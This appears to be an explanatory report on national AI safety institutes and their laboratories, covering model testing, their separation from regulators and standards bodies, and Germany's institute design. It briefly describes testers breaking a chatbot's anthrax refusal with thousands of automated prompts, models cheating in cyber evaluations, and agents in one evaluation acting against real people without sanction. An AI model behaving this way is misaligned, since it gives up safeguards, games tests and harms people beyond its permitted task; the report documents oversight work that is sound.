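# National AI Safety Laboratories: Their Mandate, Their Structure and How AI Safety Institutes Test Models

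## What a national AI safety laboratory is

A national AI safety laboratory is a state-backed body, or a unit within one, that tests advanced AI models and tells its government what the models can do and how they could cause harm. Most of these laboratories are part of AI Safety Institutes, public organisations that governments began to found in November 2023. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first institutes, Japan and Singapore followed within months, and Australia, Canada, France, India and South Korea now have them too. Not all of the institutes have "safety" in their names. The British one has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and the American one now has "standards" in its name.

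### Models, agents, safeguards and evaluations

National AI safety laboratories usually test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and plan. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, acknowledges that people dispute the term "frontier model". It also allows for testing narrower systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm is high.

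Some developers keep a model on their own servers, so an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine it closely. Others publish the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer.

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot can explain how attackers look for flaws in a network, while an agent with a command line can look for a flaw itself, try an attack, read the error message and try again. The software around the model that makes this possible is called a scaffold, and it affects test results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models with minimal scaffolds against the best agents that outside teams had built, using a public set of software engineering tasks. In late 2024 the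 better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, an improvement that a test of the bare model would have missed.

Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training it to refuse certain requests. They can fail when someone repeatedly tries to get around them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at the British institute asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

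That exercise was an evaluation, a planned test that measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. In a simpler example, staff at the AI Security Institute wrote a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. They tested people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who scored 38% on average, and then successive models. In 2022 the models scored about 40% below the human average. By 2025, the institute reported, the best scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61% of the available marks. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the institute normally repeats each task ten times and averages the results.

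A high score on biology questions does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, so the institute also runs tests that are closer to that harm. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For computer security, the AI Security Institute uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve hidden text. The harder exercises are long. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

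### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The developers of a new model know the most about it. They chose its training data, can examine it first, and employ many of the specialists who know how to look for dangers. They also want to sell it and to release it before their competitors release theirs.

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made this conflict of interest his main argument for a public tester. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that they had incentives to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He slightly overstated the point, since ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In the founding paper, the UK government wrote more carefully that most evaluations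 of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, that there was no common standard for their quality, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

This argument supports having an outside tester, but the outsider could be a university or a non-profit such as ARC Evals. The case for a state tester rests more on access to secret knowledge. Judging whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon requires knowing which answers are right, and governments guard that knowledge. Both Sunak and the founding paper held that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. Sunak also said in his speech that he did not want to "rush to regulate", and he asked how anyone could write laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. Testing would give ministers that understanding before they wrote laws.

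Such a tester works outside the company and has nothing to sell, but its independence is limited because it needs the company's cooperation. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the British institute had no regulatory power and that its researchers received no information about how developers train their top models. The institute also recruits from the companies it examines. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The testers still found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, according to the same article, so the developers' own tests had not caught everything.

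### From a taskforce to a network

The British government announced its first team for this work in April 2023, with an initial £100 million in funding. The team was a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised the taskforce the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce had during the Covid-19 pandemic.

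By September it had a new name. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that when it started, the department that housed it had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a researcher with experience of frontier AI, totalling three years. Eleven weeks of recruiting had raised the total to more than 50 years. Hogarth offered this as a rough measure of what the state could now do, though it equally shows how little the state could do before. He called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but it followed the department's ordinary rules on spending and conflicts of interest.

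The international commitment came at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in the session on testing. Its outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was not legally binding. It left developers responsible for testing their own models. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place before and after release, and planned to invest in public testing capability "depending on their circumstances".

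On the second day of the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and its research team moved to the new body. The United States had announced its own institute the day before, with a different brief based on an existing risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American institute was to turn this framework into concrete steps for evaluating models and reducing risks, and then into technical guidance for federal agencies. Other countries could copy this approach or the British one, which began with the models themselves.

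Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul. They agreed on the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which welcomed the new institutes and declared a shared ambition to form an international network. The UK government told the press that this network would connect institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", but the agreed text was looser and covered public bodies that facilitate "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". A country could therefore found an institute that writes guidance and never tests a model.

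### Three meanings of "laboratory"

A national AI safety laboratory is usually the testing arm of an institute, although people often use the two words interchangeably. The British institute, for example, has teams that attack models' safeguards, measure their chemical and biological capabilities and build the software on which the tests run. It also has tasks that need no laboratory, such as awarding research grants, signing agreements with foreign governments and, in its early days, supplying the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI.

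A laboratory can also be a separate research body that serves a government centre, as the proposed US National AI Laboratory would. The centre then sets the questions and deals with ministers and companies, while the laboratory's scientists do much of the technical work.

The third use is loose. The headline in The New York Times calls the whole British institute a "lab", including its grant-making and diplomacy. Confusingly, people in the industry also call AI companies "AI labs", as CSIS did when it reported that seven of them had agreed to have their next models tested in Britain.

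From here on, "laboratory" means the part of an institute that does the technical testing and research, or a separate body that does this work for it. "Institute" means the whole organisation, and "developers" means the companies that build AI models. A laboratory consists mostly of researchers, software and access to large amounts of computing power, with outside experts and ordinary laboratories for the occasional physical experiment.

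### A lab that is not a tester

The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026, is a useful test case for the definition. It fits in several ways, as it has £100 million of public money and a national mission, and will work with frontier models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) compares it with the AI Security Institute because both are meant to attract technical talent and move quickly.

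It uses the models differently, as tools for studying outbreaks. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Its published mission does not include measuring what malicious users could do with a model or reporting on that to ministers, so it falls outside the definition, whatever its name. If it later took on such measurements, the unit that made them would meet the definition.

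In Britain, the AI Security Institute still does that work. Two days after the announcement, the institute published two biology studies. One tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. The other examined whether developers of open-weight protein models can make them safer by filtering the training data. The same funding package also gave the institute a separate £120 million, according to *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Bloomberg.

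The new lab's legal form and backers would also be ill-suited to a body that tests AI models. It is an independent non-profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, twice the government's share. The journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that this support comes as credits and model access, not cash. That is generous support for a lab that develops vaccines with AI, but a body that had to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could hardly take two thirds of its resources from them and still claim to be independent of commercial pressure.

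### The jobs a laboratory may have

Governments have given their laboratories different mixtures of work. Most of it falls under five headings, and the British institute has done some of each:

- Testing models. This includes closed models, before release where the developer allows it, and open-weight models once they are public. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.
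- Research on test methods. A careless test gives a wrong answer. The institute's researchers have shown that a cap on the computing power an agent may use lowers its measured ability, and they found cheating by models in all of their cyber capability evaluations.
- Advice to government. The laboratory explains its results to ministers, regulators and security agencies, often in private. The institute has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced models.
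- Technical input to standards. At Bletchley governments agreed to work towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards. Laboratories can supply the measurements and draft practices for these. In October 2026 the institute set out which technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need.
- Response to incidents. The Seoul text names the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents as a field for cooperation. When something goes wrong, a laboratory can reconstruct what a model did and why. In 2026 the institute had to do this for an accident of its own, after agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

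## Separating the laboratory's work from that of standards bodies and regulators

A laboratory that advises ministers and contributes to standards does work that overlaps with that of standards bodies, which also write about testing, and regulators, which also deal with dangerous products. The three are easiest to tell apart by what each produces and whether anyone has to obey it.

A laboratory measures and reports how many times a model did something under certain conditions. The report has no legal force, and a developer may dispute or ignore it.

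Standards bodies produce agreed methods or specifications. The best known are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. NIST's slide presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) quotes ISO's definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Consensus distinguishes a standard from a guideline, which one agency can write alone. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

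A regulator makes binding decisions. It can use the powers a legislature has given it to demand information, order changes or impose penalties, and a company that disagrees must comply or appeal.

Accreditation bodies, such as the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), check whether testing firms are competent. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that UKAS certify the private firms that evaluate AI. Private auditors examine a developer's models or safety claims for a fee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that this creates a conflict of interest if developers can choose their auditors.

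### One finding in three places

In a hypothetical test, a national laboratory gives a new model a command line and lets it attack a simulated company network. The model completes the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The laboratory reports this result along with the computing budget, the tools the model had and the fact that nobody was defending the network. It also reports that, if the attempts are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The finding is alarming, but it does not yet require anyone to act.

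The developer then runs the same attack with a smaller computing budget and fails in all ten attempts. Both sides may have measured correctly. Their results may not even conflict, because zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

A standard could make results from different laboratories comparable by specifying the number of attempts, the minimum budget, the tools, whether a person may give the model hints, and how to report uncertainty. If it required 100 attempts and the model succeeded in 30, the interval for its success rate would shrink to between 21% and 40%. A standard can also include a pass mark, but a developer whose model misses it breaks no law unless a statute refers to that standard.

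The regulator has to decide whether the company may sell the model freely, only to vetted customers, or not at all. Besides the success rate, it would need to know how well the safeguards keep attackers out, whether models already on the market can do the same, and how much the people who defend networks would gain. Two competent regulators could read the same measurement and decide differently, because they have to weigh harms against benefits. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

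Mistakes in testing, standard-setting and regulation also need different remedies. Another laboratory can repeat a faulty test, a committee can revise a poor standard, and a court can overturn an unlawful decision. When one organisation does all three, an outsider who objects to a ban may struggle to tell which one went wrong.

### Organisations that do more than one job

Real organisations often combine these functions. One example is the American institute of 2023, which this report calls the US centre from here on. The US government renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in October 2026. It belongs to NIST, a measurement and standards agency with no regulatory power over AI developers.

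In its March 2026 presentation, NIST divided the work between two units. The US centre leads evaluations and makes voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, an older and broader research unit, works on measurement science and standards. Their work overlaps because the centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes writing guidelines with the rest of NIST and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

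NIST houses a laboratory and contributes heavily to standards, but it is not a standards body in ISO's sense. Its staff describe government agencies in the American system as one set of stakeholders among many when a committee writes a standard. Neither NIST's measurements nor its guidelines can stop a developer from selling a model.

The US centre lacks regulatory powers, but it is not politically neutral. Its mandate includes representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. It also faces political pressure at home. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, and the centre had stopped publishing its research.

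The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to classify. It enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and can evaluate those models itself. It also represents the EU in the International Network, the group of national institutes agreed on in Seoul. Most of the network's members have no enforcement powers, so membership is a poor guide to a body's legal powers. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes Germany's planned institute, DE-AISI, as having a "purely non-regulatory mandate" that differs from the AI Office's enforcement role.

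The distinction still works for the AI Office if one applies it to tasks instead of organisations. Its staff do a laboratory's work when they measure what a model can do, and the Commission regulates when it fines a developer based on those measurements. But a developer may care less about this distinction than about an enforcer seeing whatever it shows the testers.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, goes furthest in combining the jobs. ABC News describes how it crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and then sets national standards for vehicle safety. Carmakers have to obey them, so in the terms used here these standards count as regulation. NHTSA is therefore both a laboratory and a regulator, which raises the question of why an AI institute should not be both too.

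### The argument for a tester without powers

The usual answer starts from the institutes' need for access. The argument has three steps:

1. A laboratory needs the developer's cooperation to test a frontier model well.
2. Developers cooperate less with a body that can punish them.
3. Therefore, the body that tests should not be the body that regulates.

A laboratory most needs developers' cooperation when testing closed models before release. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it receive their major new models before and after release (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). Without such an agreement or the legal power to require access, a laboratory has to wait until the model is released.

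A laboratory needs no such agreement to test an open-weight model. The US centre evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, NIST reports, and later assessed another, GLM-5.2. Anyone can buy access to a closed model once it is on sale, but the developer can still help testers by explaining how its safeguards work.

Developers plausibly share less with a body that has regulatory powers, but the evidence for this is indirect. A developer that gives a regulator an unfinished model may also be giving it evidence for a later case, so the developer's lawyers have reason to share as little as they can. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups in Germany used this reasoning to argue that DE-AISI should be clearly distinct from the cybersecurity and network regulators, so that developers would trust it. The cybersecurity regulator has said that the institute will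 do no regulatory or market surveillance work.

Developers have voluntarily submitted facial recognition algorithms to NIST since 2017, and NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Brookings presented this as a model for testing frontier AI. It shows that companies will submit their products to a government tester that cannot punish them, but these companies had a commercial reason to do so, since buyers use the rankings to compare products. A developer gains less from a published finding that its model can help with a cyberattack.

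A laboratory without enforcement powers can also lose developers' cooperation for reasons unrelated to regulation. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Staying out of regulation may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it does not protect a laboratory from intervention by the developers' governments.

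The argument also assumes, often without its supporters saying so, that the cooperation a tester would lose by gaining powers is more valuable than the powers themselves. Whether this is true depends on how much a government already knows. When the UK government put testing before rules in 2023, it had little idea of what to prohibit, so access was more valuable than a power to punish. Powers may become more valuable once testers have repeatedly found the same serious problems.

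Some supporters have a different reason for not giving the laboratory regulatory powers. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, welcomed the institute's technical talent and said that its lack of these powers settled most of the author's concerns about political economy. People who distrust AI regulators can therefore accept a public laboratory, which gives it a better chance of surviving a change of government.

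### Objections

NHTSA is a counterexample because it both tests cars and penalizes carmakers. The argument for separating these roles rests on the tester needing the company's cooperation, but NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it even if the carmaker refuses to cooperate.

How far this applies to AI depends on the model. The case for separation is weak for open-weight models, which a laboratory can treat much as NHTSA treats a car, but much stronger for closed models before release. Waiting for release would also be riskier with AI. NHTSA can wait for a car to reach the dealer and can order a recall, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. A binding rule on car crashes can also last, because the forces in a collision stay the same from year to year, while a new AI model may be able to do things that last year's tests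 did not cover.

A legislature could also compel developers to give access, so that testing would not need their cooperation. A company that withholds trial results from a medicines regulator cannot sell its drug, so the regulator does not depend on goodwill. Britain has moved some way towards such a power for AI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

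In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology from overseas. The two positions are compatible, since a power to inspect some companies need not require testing every model. But his warning points to a real limit, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Britain can make testing a condition of sale, but developers can choose not to sell there. NHTSA has more leverage because few large carmakers would give up the American market.

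Testing can be mandatory without making the tester a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented in June on a US framework in which the US centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute pointed out that the requirement binds only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. At the time of the Associated Press report, the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. On that budget, the centre might often miss the deadline, so developers could wait for it to pass.

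The most practical complaint is that developers can ignore a tester without powers. The MPs said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public tester and the company disagree about safety. The last matters most to a laboratory, because a test has little value if nobody acts on a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, came to a similar view in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the group's view: the UK institute had world-class technical capacity but remained "disconnected from regulatory action".

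The findings of a tester without legal powers are not always ignored, though. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed flaws that the UK institute had found in the model, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the UK institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, The New York Times reported. These cases do not show what happens when a fix is expensive or would delay an important release, which is when a legal power would matter most.

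Some critics want to merge the laboratory's work with the regulator's. The campaign group ControlAI proposed in 2025 that the UK institute itself become a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. In *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a national laboratory called AI Sentinel that would become the "brain" of a regulator. It reasoned that controlling AI is still a research problem. An AI regulator has to keep inventing new tests, whereas a lift regulator can use the same one for decades. If the people who invent the tests work elsewhere, the AI regulator may end up enforcing outdated ones.

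The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene against harms. The laboratory could then stay a separate body and pass its results to the regulator. But passing on every bad result weakens the case for separation, because developers would have almost as much reason to be guarded with the laboratory as with the regulator. If results stay confidential, developers can talk more freely but the regulator learns nothing from the tests. The rules on who may see which results therefore matter more than whether the laboratory and the regulator are separate organisations.

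A reasonable compromise is to require a minimum by law, such as access to the model and disclosure of serious findings, and keep the rest voluntary. Developers could then discuss early versions and unfinished safeguards with the laboratory without sharing every conversation with a regulator. A country with a small market may be unable to secure even this minimum unless it acts with others.

### How test methods become standards

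Laboratories have more direct influence on standards than on regulation, because a committee that wants to standardise a test needs people who have run one. A standard can include a laboratory's method, especially the choices that turned out to change the result. It rarely includes the results themselves, because a score describes one model and will soon be out of date.

The first step is often a guideline. In January 2026, the US centre published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers. The centre explained in NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that the practices reflected its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the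 tests, and analyse and report the results. It was open for public comment for 60 days, and following it is voluntary. A newer draft, on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it, is open for comment until February 2027.

A guideline like this can become binding in practice without becoming a standard. The US centre has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. If a purchasing contract requires a particular test, a developer that wants the contract has to accept the test.

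A method has to pass through a committee to become an international standard, and NIST is trying to speed this up with its "Zero Drafts" project. People in the field told NIST that they needed AI standards quickly and that a wide range of experts should help write them, which are hard to achieve together. NIST therefore does much of the work before a committee takes over. It selects a topic, publishes an outline, gathers comments, writes and revises a draft, and then submits the text as a proposal to a standards body.

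The planned draft on AI testing would go to INCITS/AI, according to its NIST outline. This private-sector-led committee represents the United States on SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. Other countries' experts can change the text there, so NIST can only propose. By the end of July 2026, the testing document was still an outline, while a companion draft on documenting models and datasets had reached public comment. The testing draft will offer a general framework rather than specific methods. For the invented cyberattack, it might help testers define their objective and state their test's limits, but it would not tell them how many attempts to run.

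Singapore went further in April 2026 by proposing ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The standard covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. The proposal came before a plenary meeting of SC 42 in Singapore, for which organisers expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, an announcement by the government agency Enterprise Singapore.

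According to Enterprise Singapore, the proposed standard builds on test tools that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had already developed. These include a toolkit called AI Verify and a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on large language models. IMDA also regulates telecoms and media, so a body with regulatory powers can develop the methods behind a standard. The standard is meant to produce results that are easier to reproduce and compare, which the developer and the laboratory in the invented example lacked.

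It is still only a proposal. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* noted that ISO standards usually go through several years of review and ballots before publication. Developers may release many new models in that time, so a standard that prescribed particular tasks could be obsolete when it appeared. In its ranking of priorities, NIST also considers testing methods and metrics ready for standardisation, but thinks that test datasets need more scientific work. Rules for repeating a test and reporting uncertainty should also stay useful for longer than any single simulated network.

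Shared software can spread a method faster than a standards committee can. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the established tool for the whole industry. Evaluators who use the same software can start working in similar ways without a formal vote. But no committee has weighed the choices built into Inspect, and other countries have less say in those choices than they would at ISO.

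The table below compares these functions. One organisation can appear in several rows, as NHTSA would for cars.

| Function | Output | Legal force | Typical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | A measurement of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards | None | The UK institute; the US centre |
| Standard-setting | An agreed method or specification | None, unless a law or contract adopts it | ISO and IEC |
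| Regulation | A permission, order or penalty | Binding, subject to appeal | The EU AI Office; NHTSA for cars |
| Accreditation | Confirmation that a tester is competent | None, unless a law or contract requires it | UKAS |
| Private audit | A report or certificate for a client | None, unless a law or contract gives it effect | Commercial assurance firms |

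## Choosing the scope, legal form and host

A government that keeps testing apart from regulation still has to decide what its institute will study, what legal form it will take, and which ministry and city will host it. Germany opened its institute before making most of these decisions, so its case shows both the options and the drawbacks of postponing the choice.

In Seoul in May 2024, Germany agreed to support the creation of AI Safety Institutes, but it took two more years to found its own. The matter became more urgent in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its model Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems. The German government at first had no access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, which also reports Anthropic's warning. On 8 June 2026 the government's National Security Council decided to establish the institute, DE-AISI.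 By early August, Pralle and colleagues report, a spokesperson for the digital ministry had confirmed that a starting "nucleus" was at work. It draws on staff and expertise at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). The formal announcement followed on 31 August. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute started work in Berlin without a photo call.

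On 27 October the German parliament's news service reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding (the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)). Berlin is the site for the first phase only.

### Narrow and broad mandates

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, describes a narrow mandate. DE-AISI would study what frontier models mean for national security and sovereignty, focusing on cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and mass manipulation. It would test models, research safeguards, write regular assessments for ministries and work with institutes abroad. It would not cover labour law, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics, because Bitkom thinks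 other bodies already handle these competently.

Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, favour a much broader mandate. According to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, they also want the institute to study privacy, ethics, how people supervise AI systems, and the use of AI at work and in medicine, public services and law enforcement.

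Bitkom and DFKI both have an interest in the outcome. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, some of which may not want a new public body to examine how they use AI on their employees or customers. DFKI could gain work and money from a broad institute that works closely with universities and research centres. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a government should not treat either paper as neutral advice.

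The broad mandate would leave fewer people for each topic. Bitkom's list has four topics, and the DFKI researchers would add seven. An institute with 60 technical staff could put 15 people on each of four topics, but only five or six on each of eleven. Someone who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work cannot usually judge whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, so the broad institute would also have to recruit doctors, employment lawyers and social scientists as well as security specialists. These recruits may be easier to find on a public salary than frontier AI researchers, but they would need managers who understand their work, and their salaries would come from the same budget.

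The narrow mandate weakens the institute's legitimacy. Most people are far more likely to encounter AI when they apply for a job or go to a hospital than to be affected by its use in terrorism. They may reasonably ask why a publicly funded institute ignores the uses that affect them, especially if the industry association asked for those exclusions. A broad mandate also creates a legitimacy problem, because it includes political questions such as how closely an employer may monitor its staff. An institute would exceed its authority if it presented its answer to such a question as a technical finding. Bitkom wants what it calls mission discipline partly to help the institute resist political capture and protect its technical reputation.

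Bitkom's assumption that other bodies can cover the excluded topics is only partly convincing. A data protection authority has the legal powers to act on privacy, but it may have nobody who can run a serious test of a frontier model. One possible remedy, found in Bitkom's own paper, is for other parts of government to draw on DE-AISI's technical expertise, as British departments regularly do with the UK institute. The data protection authority would still decide what the law permits, and DE-AISI would help it find out what the model does. This would meet much of the DFKI researchers' concern without eleven permanent teams. DE-AISI would need to limit such requests, perhaps to a fixed share of staff time, because they could crowd out its own research.

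Kevin Baum wrote a concept for a German institute with two other DFKI researchers and colleagues from other research centres. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, he warns against building another isolated centre and proposes "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, developers, industry, science and the authorities. An institute designed this way can cover a wider scope with fewer employees, but its staff spend much of their week on coordination, and it depends on partners whose priorities it does not set.

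The government has started with a narrow scope and promised to broaden it. Pralle and colleagues read the National Security Council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity, with the nucleus adding wider safety questions. The digital ministry plans to expand the institute's topics and capacity in a second phase. The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also mentions the task of reviewing laws for use in a crisis.

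Starting with a narrow scope is sensible, because a new team has to prove that it can do one thing well. But Pralle and colleagues point out that developers will want to know whether the institute may later move towards regulation, which makes it less sensible to leave the second phase vague. The government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing now which topics the institute may add and which tasks, such as enforcement, it will never take on.

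A mandate must also specify which models it covers. If DE-AISI may examine only large general-purpose models, it will miss genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If it may examine any AI system that could conceivably cause harm, its narrow mandate becomes a broad one. Pralle and colleagues suggest including specialised models that can create risks comparable to those of the most capable general ones. Because this rule depends on a model's risk rather than its type, it should still apply when developers change how they build models.

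### Five legal forms

The legal form determines how the institute can hire people, what it can pay them and who can give it orders. A government has five main options, and each has a different weakness.

A unit inside a ministry is the simplest of the five options. Its staff work close to ministers, can receive secret information through existing channels, and answer to parliament through the minister. It is also the least independent, since a minister can redirect its work or hold back a report. Civil service pay is the other usual drawback, but a government can make exceptions. The UK institute belongs to a ministry and, according to Pralle and colleagues, pays more competitive salaries than the rest of the civil service.

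A unit inside an existing agency can start fastest, because it can borrow staff, offices and computers. The German nucleus was working about eight weeks after the decision to found the institute. A security agency such as the BSI also has procedures for handling secrets. However, the unit usually inherits its parent's pay scales and hiring rules, and its parent's budget cuts affect it too. In November 2026, the governing parties tightened the targets for job cuts in the federal administration (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). Unless the budget law made an exception, an AI unit might have to request new posts while its parent agency was cutting jobs.

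A university centre would have a supply of young researchers and the academic freedom to publish findings that embarrass a minister, at least while its funding was safe. But universities depend on open discussion and international staff, which would make it hard to handle classified information about weapons. A minister who had to answer for a bad assessment would also have little authority over the professor who wrote it. A university would probably be better as a partner for particular studies, or as the operator of a separate laboratory with its own secure premises.

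Most of the German proposals favour a GmbH, a limited liability company under private law, with the federal government as its only shareholder. Bitkom supports this form, as does KIRA, a German non-profit that studies AI risks, in *AI Security Institute* (2025). Like KIRA, Pralle and colleagues model the proposed company on SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds risky innovation projects.

The popular GmbH form does not by itself exempt an institute from the German law that forbids bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, because parliament passed a special law for it in 2023. The same law lets SPRIND carry 30% of its annual federal funding across financial years and move it between approved purposes. If DE-AISI had the same rule and the €75 million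 a year that Bitkom proposes, it could carry over €22.5 million and buy computing time when an important model appeared, instead of having to spend the money by December.

DE-AISI would need a law of its own for these freedoms. Bitkom suggests that the cabinet set up the company quickly and that a law follow to permit higher pay and, in the medium term, access to classified information. Until then, the company would lack both, and these are what a security institute most needs. A government that wants a GmbH should therefore draft the law at the same time as the articles of association, the company's founding rules.

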